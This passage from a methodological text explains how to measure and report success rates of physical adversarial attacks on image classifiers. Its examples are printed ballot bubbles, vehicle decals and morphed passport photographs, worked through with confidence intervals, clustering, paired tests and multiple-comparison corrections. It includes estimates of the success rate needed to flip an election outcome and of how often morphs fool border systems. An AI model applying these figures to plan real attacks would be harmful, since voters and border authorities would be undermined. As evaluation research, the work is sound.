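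AdvScene's overall rate also makes it look more accurate than it was. The overall rate was within 0.7 points of the measured rate, but the rates for the two most distant groups were about 15 and 17 points too high. For both simulations, the error in the overall rate was smaller than the error in seven of the eight groups.

The overall figure averages every photograph equally, so a group counts in proportion to its size. If group g has n_g photographs and a success rate of S_g,

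overall success rate = Σ n_g S_g / Σ n_g.

The published table doesn't give the number of photographs in each group. If each group counted equally, the measured rate would be 39.3% and the simple simulation's 42.1%, so the gap would shrink from 6.5 to 2.8 points. If the close, steep-angle group made up a tenth of the photographs, it alone would add 6.0 points to the gap. The overall comparison therefore depends partly on the camera positions the researchers used.

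The weights should reflect how people will use the system, so equal weights aren't automatically better. For printed and scanned images, the groups might be scanners, printers or kinds of paper. Suppose an attack succeeds on 5% of sheets on an office's old scanner and 40% on its new one. If the old scanner reads 80% of the documents, the expected success rate is 12%, but a test with equal numbers of sheets from each scanner would give 22.5%.

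Unequal groups can even reverse a comparison between two classifiers, as these invented results show.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B | Both scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended classifier | 8 of 80 (10%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Defended classifier | 1 of 20 (5%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 41 of 100 (41%) |

The defence lowers the success rate on each scanner, but the combined rate is twice as high with it because most of the defended classifier's sheets went through scanner B, where the attack works better. Weighting the scanners equally gives rates of 35% without the defence and 27.5% with it. The tester can avoid the problem by putting the same number of sheets through each scanner for both classifiers.

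Yuan and Zhang recommend describing the range of conditions under which an attack works, which they call its operational envelope. For printed-and-scanned images, this could be a table of success rates by printer, scanner and resolution, with an average only where the tester can justify the weights.

### Several attacks on one image

Testers usually try more than one attack and report the rate of the strongest. But a weaker attack may succeed on images where the strongest one fails. Let gᵢₐ = 1 if attack a succeeds on image i, and 0 otherwise. For n eligible images,

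best single attack = maxₐ Σᵢ gᵢₐ / n

worst case per image = Σᵢ maxₐ gᵢₐ / n.

The first formula calculates each attack's success rate and keeps the highest. The second counts an image as a success if any attack works on it, then averages over the images.

Suppose three attacks each succeed on 30% of images. The worst-case success rate, meaning the share of images on which at least one attack succeeds, is 30% if they all succeed on the same images, 90% if no two succeed on the same image, and 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%, if their successes are independent. The tester can't tell which of these applies from the three separate rates, and so has to keep the result of every attack on every image.

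Kamal and colleagues report their six attacks separately, but their results still bound the worst-case error rate per image, provided every attack started from the same 1,000 bubbles. At the budgets they treat as invisible, VGG-16 misclassified 292 prints under the ℓ1 attack, 54 under ℓ2 and one under the other four combined. Its worst-case error rate is therefore between 29.2% and 34.7%. For ResNet-20, the rate is between 2.9% and 6.5%.

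For the support vector machine, three attacks caused about 400 to 450 errors each, so the limits are 44.8% and 100%. If all the errors were on blank bubbles, the upper limit would be 50%. Anyone with the saved labels could calculate the exact figures without printing anything more.

As with repeated prints, each extra attack gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake unrelated to the attack. ResNet-20 misread 2.4% of clean prints. If those errors occurred at random, it would misread at least one of six clean prints for 13.6% of bubbles. This is more than the 6.5% upper limit for the six attacks, so combining them gives no evidence that ResNet-20 is vulnerable. The tester should calculate the worst case over six matched controls in the same way and compare it with the worst case over the six attacks.

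The worst case per image is the right figure for an attacker who knows which attack will work on each image. An attacker with access to the classifier and a similar printer and scanner may come close to that figure. An attacker who has to use the same attack on every image can do no better than the best single attack, and may do worse if they choose it from digital results, because attacks can rank differently after printing and scanning.

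Combining attacks can also widen the perturbation budget. When one attack has an ℓ∞ limit and another an ℓ1 limit, an image counts as a success if either attack works within its own limit. This is reasonable if observers would overlook both kinds of change. But if a developer claimed protection only against ℓ∞ attacks, the report should also give the result for those attacks alone.

### How tests of face morphs combine results

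Researchers who test morphed passport photographs already combine results across several attempts and several recognition systems. A successful morph lets two people use the same passport. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, a morph does not need to be optimised against a particular classifier, but the same counting methods are useful for both.

*Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues, 2022) reviews the existing measures. The basic one is the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), the share of morphs that a face-recognition system matches to both people. Its variants differ in how they treat multiple attempts by each person.

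| Measure | How it counts one morph |
|---|---|
| MMPMR | Succeeds if both people match on a single attempt each |
| MinMax-MMPMR | Succeeds if each person matches on at least one attempt |
| ProdAvg-MMPMR | Multiplies the share of attempts on which one person matches by the share for the other |
| Fully mated MMPMR (FMMPMR) | Succeeds only if both people match on every attempt |

The tester should combine results for each image before averaging across images, as ProdAvg-MMPMR does for face morphs. Suppose one morph always matches Anna and never Beth, while another always matches Beth and never Anna. Each woman's average match rate is 50%, and multiplying these averages gives 25%, even though neither morph would work in a passport shared by both women. Multiplying the two women's match rates within each morph first gives zero for both morphs, so the average is correctly zero.

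Ferrara and colleagues add a second dimension, the number of recognition systems that a morph can fool. Their morphing attack potential is a table with attempts as rows and systems as columns. The entry in row r and column c is the share of morphs that match each contributing person on at least r attempts in at least c systems.

They tested 3,703 printed and scanned morphs on four publicly available recognition systems. Each person had ten images that simulated the view from a border gate camera. This is part of their table.

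| Attempts that must match | At least one system | At least two | At least three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 39.1% | 16.3% | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| At least 5 | 22.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| All 10 | 7.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The same scans therefore give a success rate of 39.1% or almost zero, depending on what the attackers need. The 39.1% rate is the most generous because it requires only one match per person on any system. The 1.3% rate applies to attackers who don't know which of the four systems they will face but can try up to ten times. The 7.0% rate applies when both people must match every time but the attackers can choose the system.

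Even the 39.1% may be too high for attackers who have to use a single system. Under the paper's formula, the first column counts a morph even if Anna matches on one system and Beth on another. If both must pass the same gate, the tester should count the morph only if both match on the same system. The last column avoids this problem because it requires both people to match on all four systems.

Inaccurate recognition systems can make morphs look less effective than they are. The researchers set each system's threshold so that it wrongly accepted 0.1% of comparisons between different people. One system then rejected 6.2% of genuine attempts with printed and scanned photographs, but the other three rejected between 28.4% and 32.2%. If those rejections were independent, an honest traveller would have only a 32% chance of passing all four systems on a single attempt. Ferrara and colleagues warn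 that such inaccurate systems would be unusable in practice and make the morphs' attack potential look lower. They recommend combining only systems with similar and acceptable accuracy.

The table also can't show which systems are vulnerable, because each column gives only the number of systems that a morph fooled. The tester should therefore also report the rate for each system.

The idea is now part of an international standard. ISO/IEC 20059, *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025), includes a method for measuring the morphing attack potential of a morphing technique. The standard covers image-based morphs of faces, irises and fingers.

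A tester of adversarial prints could build a similar table, with successful prints as rows and scanners or classifiers as columns. The rows would need new data, because each attempt in the morph test compares a new picture of the traveller with the same scanned passport photograph. Ten attempts therefore don't show how results vary over ten prints. The requirement that two people match has no equivalent for a ballot bubble, but it has one for a forged form that must fool a classifier in two fields.

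### From a success rate to an election result

Even a well-chosen success rate doesn't measure how much harm an attack could do. Mahmood and colleagues describe a close race in which 12% of ballots leave the contest blank and every ballot carries the attack. A success rate of 10% changes the winner, turning a lead of 41.5% to 39.5% into a deficit of 40.3% to 40.7%.

The votes gained from blank contests aren't enough to change the winner, since 40.7% is still below 41.5%. The result also depends on the assumption that 30% of voters whose ballots are returned as overvotes resubmit them unchanged. Mahmood and colleagues say that, in their experience, voters often resubmit such ballots, but don't measure how often. If every affected voter completed a new ballot and the machine read it correctly, the leader would still win.

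For a two-candidate race, the change in the lead is

share of ballots attacked × success rate × (blank share + resubmitted share × leader's share).

With the corrected vote shares of 45% and 43%, the part in brackets is 12 + 0.3 × 45, or 25.5 points. If every ballot is attacked, the two-point lead disappears at a success rate of 7.8%.

The threshold varies by place. The 12% is close to the share of blank contests in Nevada's state legislative races in 2020, but the share in North Carolina was 4.7%. In a North Carolina race with the same two-point lead and the same share of resubmitted ballots, a success rate of 10% would cut the lead by 1.93 points, and the leader would still win by 0.07 points.

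The calculation also assumes that the attack succeeds equally often whether or not the voter marked the other candidate. It requires the printed success rate on blank bubbles alone. If a tester instead used CaiT's error rate over blank and filled bubbles together, 49.9%, the estimated effect would be about half what it should be.

Kamal and colleagues treat the election as a random process. Each of N voters independently chooses the leader with probability p_b, chooses the other candidate or leaves the contest blank. A ballot carries the attack with probability p_c. If Δ is the leader's original advantage, the expected advantage after the attack is

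Δ − p_c(1 + Δ − p_b).

In the 45% to 43% race, this is 2 − 57p_c points. The 57-point swing is larger than the 25.5 points above because this model discards every overvote instead of 30% of them. An election office therefore needs to know what happens to its overvotes before it can decide what success rate is tolerable.

The attack never fails in the model, so a tester has to replace p_c with q, the share of ballots attacked multiplied by the printed success rate. This works if failures are independent across ballots. At the 3.5% calculated earlier for this race, the candidates are only tied on average, so each has about an even chance of winning.

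For the attacker's candidate to win with 95% probability, the expected advantage must be large enough to outweigh chance variation in the votes:

q(1 + Δ − p_b) − Δ ≥ 1.645 · √(Var/N).

Var is the variance of one ballot's contribution to the lead, about 0.86 here. In a race with 34,000 votes, roughly the average for Nevada's legislature, q has to be 5.0%, so a printed success rate of 5% would be enough if every ballot carried the attack.

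The 95% depends heavily on the attack succeeding or failing independently on each ballot. Suppose instead that the attack works on every ballot with one scanner model and on none with any other, and there is a 5% chance that the election office uses the vulnerable model. The average success rate is still 5%, but the attacker's candidate has only about a 5% chance of winning.

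## How precise is the reported rate?

In the race with 34,000 votes, an attack needs a printed success rate of 5.0% to give the attacker's candidate a 95% chance of winning. In the 2025 ballot study, ResNet-20 misread 19 of 500 attacked blank bubbles (3.8%) at a budget of 16/255. Another 500 prints would probably have given a different count. Even if the prints are independent of each other, the result is consistent with any true success rate from about 2.4% to 5.9%, so we can't tell from it whether the attack reaches the 5.0% threshold.

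### An interval for one rate

A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the observed count. If a tester repeated the whole test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually do is called the coverage. For k successes in n independent trials, the usual textbook formula is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

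where p̂ = k/n is the measured rate. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one.

This formula assumes that measured rates follow a bell curve, and it estimates the width of the curve from p̂. Both steps are unreliable when successes or failures are rare. Near 0%, the real distribution is lopsided because a count can't fall below zero. With no successes in 20 prints, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, although 20 failures don't prove that the attack never works.

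In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 trials per test, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. In an example with 20 trials from *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), they contained it 85.1% of the time on average, and almost never for the most extreme rates.

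A larger sample doesn't reliably solve the problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials but 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from the tests with exactly one success, about 15% of the total. Their intervals end just above 0.5% with 591 trials and just below it with 592, so with 592 they all miss the true rate. Coverage can be too low even when the tester expects at least five successes and five failures, which textbooks often treat as enough to use the formula. For example, 40 trials at a true rate of 50% easily meet that condition, but coverage is only 91.9%.

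The Wilson interval works better. It contains every candidate rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate. As *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains, it calculates the standard error from p instead of p̂. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. If a test produces k successes, the upper limit is the true rate at which k or fewer successes would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the true rate at which k or more would.

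| Successes | Textbook formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 1 of 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 4 of 20 | 2.5% to 37.5% | 8.1% to 41.6% | 5.7% to 43.7% |
| 19 of 500 | 2.1% to 5.5% | 2.4% to 5.9% | 2.3% to 5.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, they suggest a simpler method that gives similar results. It adds about two successes and two failures to the counts, then applies the textbook formula. The exact interval still suits a claim that an attack rarely works, because its coverage never falls below the stated 95%.

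The acceptable margin of error depends on the rate. A margin of one percentage point is precise for a rate of 20% but nearly useless for one of 0.5%. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) therefore recommends setting the margin relative to the rate. By the textbook formula, a margin of half the rate requires about 60 independent trials at 20%, but about 1,500 at 1%.

### Why twenty scans are not twenty images

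These formulas all assume independent trials. Suppose a tester scans 50 attacked images 20 times each. An image that fools the classifier on one scan is more likely than the others to fool it on the next, so a second scan of the same image adds less information than a scan of a new one.

The within-image correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is 0 if trials of the same image are no more alike than trials of different images, and 1 if an image always gives the same result. With m trials per image, grouping multiplies the variance of the measured rate by the design effect:

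design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, this is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,000 trials therefore carry as much information as about 95 independent ones (1,000/10.5). At a success rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error grows from 2.5 percentage points to 8.0. Scanning each image 40 times would raise the equivalent number of independent trials only from 95 to 98, and no number of scans could raise it above 100.

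The correlation depends on which part of the process the tester repeats. In the earlier invented nested example, ρ is 0.75 for two scans of one print and 0.375 for two prints of one file. Scanning one print of each image 20 times would therefore give the same precision as about 66 independent trials, while making 20 prints of each image and scanning each print once would give the same precision as about 123.

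In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recalculated standard errors for language models' scores on reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Grouping the questions by passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large on one test but only 1.10 times as large on another.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared ways of choosing 100 mathematics problems. The score typically varied by 2.7 points between samples when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Intervals that ignored the templates were equally narrow in both cases, and their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

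### Resampling images, sheets and devices

When every image has the same number of trials, the tester can calculate one success rate per image and treat each rate as one data point. The standard error of the overall rate is then the standard deviation of the per-image rates divided by the square root of the number of images.

A bootstrap is more flexible. The tester draws 50 images at random from the original 50, putting each back after drawing it, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The tester calculates the success rate from all the trials of each drawn image, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups in this way. Resampling single trials instead would again treat the 1,000 scans as independent.

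Images that share a sheet form groups too. If each image appears on only one sheet, the tester should resample whole sheets. If the same images appear on several sheets, the tester can resample images and sheets separately, then weight each trial by the number of times its image was drawn multiplied by the number of times its sheet was drawn.

The accidental repeat in the 2026 ballot study suggests that robust accuracy depends heavily on the sheet or scanning session. Two sets of 1,000 prints gave robust accuracies that differed by 5.1 to 9.8 points, depending on the classifier. If all the prints had been independent, the standard errors of these differences would have been only 1.3 to 2.2 points. A correlation of 0.16 between bubbles on the same sheet of 96 would make the standard errors four times as large, enough to explain the gaps. Each set of 1,000 prints would then give about as much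 precision as 62 independent prints. This estimate is rough because it rests on four comparisons and the attacked files may have differed. Still, the interval of 2.4% to 5.9% for ResNet-20 is probably too narrow, because it treats 500 prints as independent.

Resampling gives unreliable intervals when there are few groups. Shrestha and colleagues resampled the three vehicles they had held out of training in their simulated decal test. One draw in nine picks the same vehicle three times, so the 95% interval runs from the lowest vehicle's result to the highest. They call such intervals conservative because an interval can exclude zero only if all three vehicles show the effect. But if the attack had no average effect and vehicles varied evenly around zero, all three would fall on the same side of zero a quarter of the time, whereas a true 95% interval would wrongly exclude zero only 5% of the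 time.

Qiu measured the same weakness with programming tasks from different software projects. Intervals from resampling whole projects had 91% coverage with eight projects, 53% with two and 0% with one. Widening ordinary intervals by the square root of a design effect estimated from earlier data gave 94% to 95% coverage. A tester with only a few sheets could likewise widen the intervals using the correlation from an earlier test on many sheets, if the printer, scanner and layout were similar.

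The same correction worked poorly for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts solves a problem, with coverage as low as 76%. Any-of-k success is the same kind of measure, so the correction needs to be checked separately for it.

Neither method can extend a result from two printers or scanners to other machines, so each device needs its own interval.

### When no attack succeeds

A test with no successes still gives an upper bound. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance equals α, usually 5%:

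upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n).

When none of n attacked prints is misread, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is close to 3/n for large n. For 0 of 20, the bound is 13.9%, lower than the 16.8% upper limit of the two-sided exact interval. VGG-16 misread none of 500 attacked prints at 16/255, so the bound for that attack is 0.6% if the prints were independent.

Shrestha and colleagues used this bound for their printed decals, which they photographed on model cars. They took 24 pairs of photographs, one with the decal and one without. In 21 pairs, the camera's simulated height was within the range of their computer simulation. The detector found the car in all 21 clean photographs, and the decal never hid the car from it. With n = 21 and α = 0.05, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or 13.3%, as they report.

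The simulated success rate was 12.1%, which is below the upper bound. At that rate, 21 independent attempts would all fail 6.7% of the time, slightly above the 5% cutoff for excluding it. Three more failures would have lowered the bound to 11.7%, enough to exclude the simulated rate.

The published bound of 13.3% optimistically assumes that the 21 pairs were independent, but they came from seven camera poses on two die-cast cars. If the pairs from each pose always succeed or fail together, the effective number of trials is 7 and the bound rises to 34.8%. If all the pairs from each car do, the effective number is 2 and the bound is 77.6%.

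One of the three excluded pairs was a success, which the researchers report. They excluded all three because the camera was too close, not because of the results. In the simulation, too, the attack worked best at low altitude. If the bound were calculated from all 23 pairs in which the detector found the clean car, it would be about 19%.

The researchers estimate that distinguishing a rate of 12.1% from zero would take about 100 usable pairs with the camera in a fixed position. They also caution that every photograph was taken from almost directly overhead and that the decal was on a pickup's cargo bed instead of its roof. They could not test segmentation on the printed decals because only 5 of the 24 clean photographs met the eligibility threshold.

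They also looked for a smaller effect, a drop in the detector's confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average drop was 0.024, and an interval that allowed for the grouping ran from 0.001 to 0.067, which excludes zero. Most of this drop came from one pose, where confidence fell by 0.150. None of the other six poses had a drop above 0.0113, and their average was 0.003.

The estimate of 100 pairs allows for some successes, whereas a test of 24 can exclude a rate of 12.1% only if every attempt fails. If the true rate is 3%, 24 independent attempts have a 52% chance of producing at least one success, in which case the test can't exclude 12.1%. With 100 attempts, the tester can still exclude it after as many as six successes, and there is a 97% chance of seeing no more than that.

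Resampling can't provide an upper bound when no attack succeeds, because every resample also contains no successes. If 50 images each fail on all 20 of their scans, the tester can count images instead of scans. The formula then gives an upper bound of 5.8% for 50 images, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 scans. If the images are independent, 5.8% is a valid bound on the any-of-20 success rate, however strongly the scans of each image are correlated. It is also a valid bound on the single-trial rate, which can't be higher than the any-of-20 rate.

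### Comparing two defences on the same images

Some source images are easier to attack than others, whichever defence the classifier has. Testing two defences on the same images removes much of this variation from the comparison. The invented results below come from 200 source images. The attacker made one version of each image against defence A and another against defence B, and the tester printed both on the same sheets.

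| | Attack succeeds against B | Attack fails against B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds against A | 30 | 20 |
| Attack fails against A | 6 | 144 |

The attack success rate is 25% against defence A and 18% against defence B. The Wilson intervals for these rates, 19.5% to 31.4% and 13.3% to 23.9%, overlap, but this does not show that the defences are equally good.

The 174 images with the same result under both defences don't show which defence is better. Of the other 26, the attack beat only A on 20 and only B on 6. If the defences were equally good, the attack would be as likely to beat only A as only B on each of these 26 images, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.9% of the time. This probability is the p-value from McNemar's exact test.

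With b = 20, c = 6 and n = 200, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

or 2.1 to 11.9 points. If a tester ignored the pairing, the interval would run from −1.0 to 15.0 points and include zero. With several prints per image, the tester can calculate the difference in success rates for each image and resample the images.

Miller recommends the same approach for language models. In one example, two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, and Miller says pairing cuts the variance by a third. The paper's formula gives a cut of one half, so detecting a three-point difference should take about 727 questions, not the 969 calculated later in the paper.

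Two defences may differ even when a test finds no clear difference between them. Suppose the attack beat only A on 10 of the 200 images and only B on another 10. The measured difference would be zero, but the interval would run from −4.4 to 4.4 points. To claim equality, the tester has to decide before the test what difference is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such limits in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be a false alarm. The equivalent check for printed images is to print the same files in two batches and compare the results.

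### Dividing the printing budget

With I images, P prints of each image and S scans of each print, the variance of the average success rate is

image variance / I + print variance / (I × P) + scan variance / (I × P × S).

Only increasing the number of images reduces all three terms. The table uses the variances from the nested example: 0.06 for images, 0.06 for prints and 0.04 for scans, of which 0.01 comes from the random defence. Every row uses 200 prints, and the average success rate is 20%.

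| Images | Prints of each image | Scans of each print | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 8.1 |
| 50 | 4 | 3 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 15.8 |

Tripling the number of scans reduces the margin of error by only 0.3 points. Using 200 images instead of 50 reduces it by 2.6 points without any extra printing.

New images may cost more than new prints if each attack takes hours to compute. The most economical number of prints per image is about

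√[(cost of preparing an image / cost of a print and scan) × (print and scan variance / image variance)].

The best number of prints per image is √(9 × 0.10/0.06), or about four, if preparing an image costs as much as nine prints, and about one if it costs the same as one print. These rules apply only to the average single-trial rate, not to any-of-k success.

To compare two defences, the tester also needs enough images to detect a difference that matters. Let d be the expected share of images on which the two results disagree, and δ the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% level, the number of independent images is about

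n = 7.85 · (d − δ²) / δ².

With d = 13% and δ = 7 points, as in the table of two defences, this gives 200 images. Testing the defences on separate images would take about 540 images for each defence to detect the same difference. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 1,130 images even with pairing.

A small pilot can supply the variances and correlations. Qiu used 15 questions to predict how much more scores would vary when all the problems came from ten templates. The median prediction was 3.49 times, close to the 3.52 times measured on other questions, although individual predictions were off by up to 16%. The design-effect formula alone gave 2.77 because it does not account for the templates coming from a small pool. The pilot should use different source images from the main test, not just new perturbations of the same images.

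### Many attacks, many claims

If a tester compared each of the 144 printed results in the 2026 ballot study with a matched control at the 5% level, about seven comparisons would look significant by chance even if none of the attacks really did better than its control. Reporting only those seven would make ineffective attacks appear to work.

*evalci* therefore corrects for every comparison the tester ran, including the unreported ones. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 144 comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/144, the next below 0.05/143, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, which suits a final claim that a particular attack works. The other method, Benjamini–Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags, which suits a search for attacks worth testing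 again.

Claims of safety across several attacks need a correction too. If six attacks each fail on all 500 of their prints, the 95% upper bound on each attack's success rate is 0.60%. To be 95% confident that all six true rates lie below a common bound, the tester can replace α = 0.05 with 0.05/6, which raises the bound to 0.95%. A tester who names one attack, one budget and one comparison as the main result before printing anything doesn't need to correct that result, and can report the others as exploratory.
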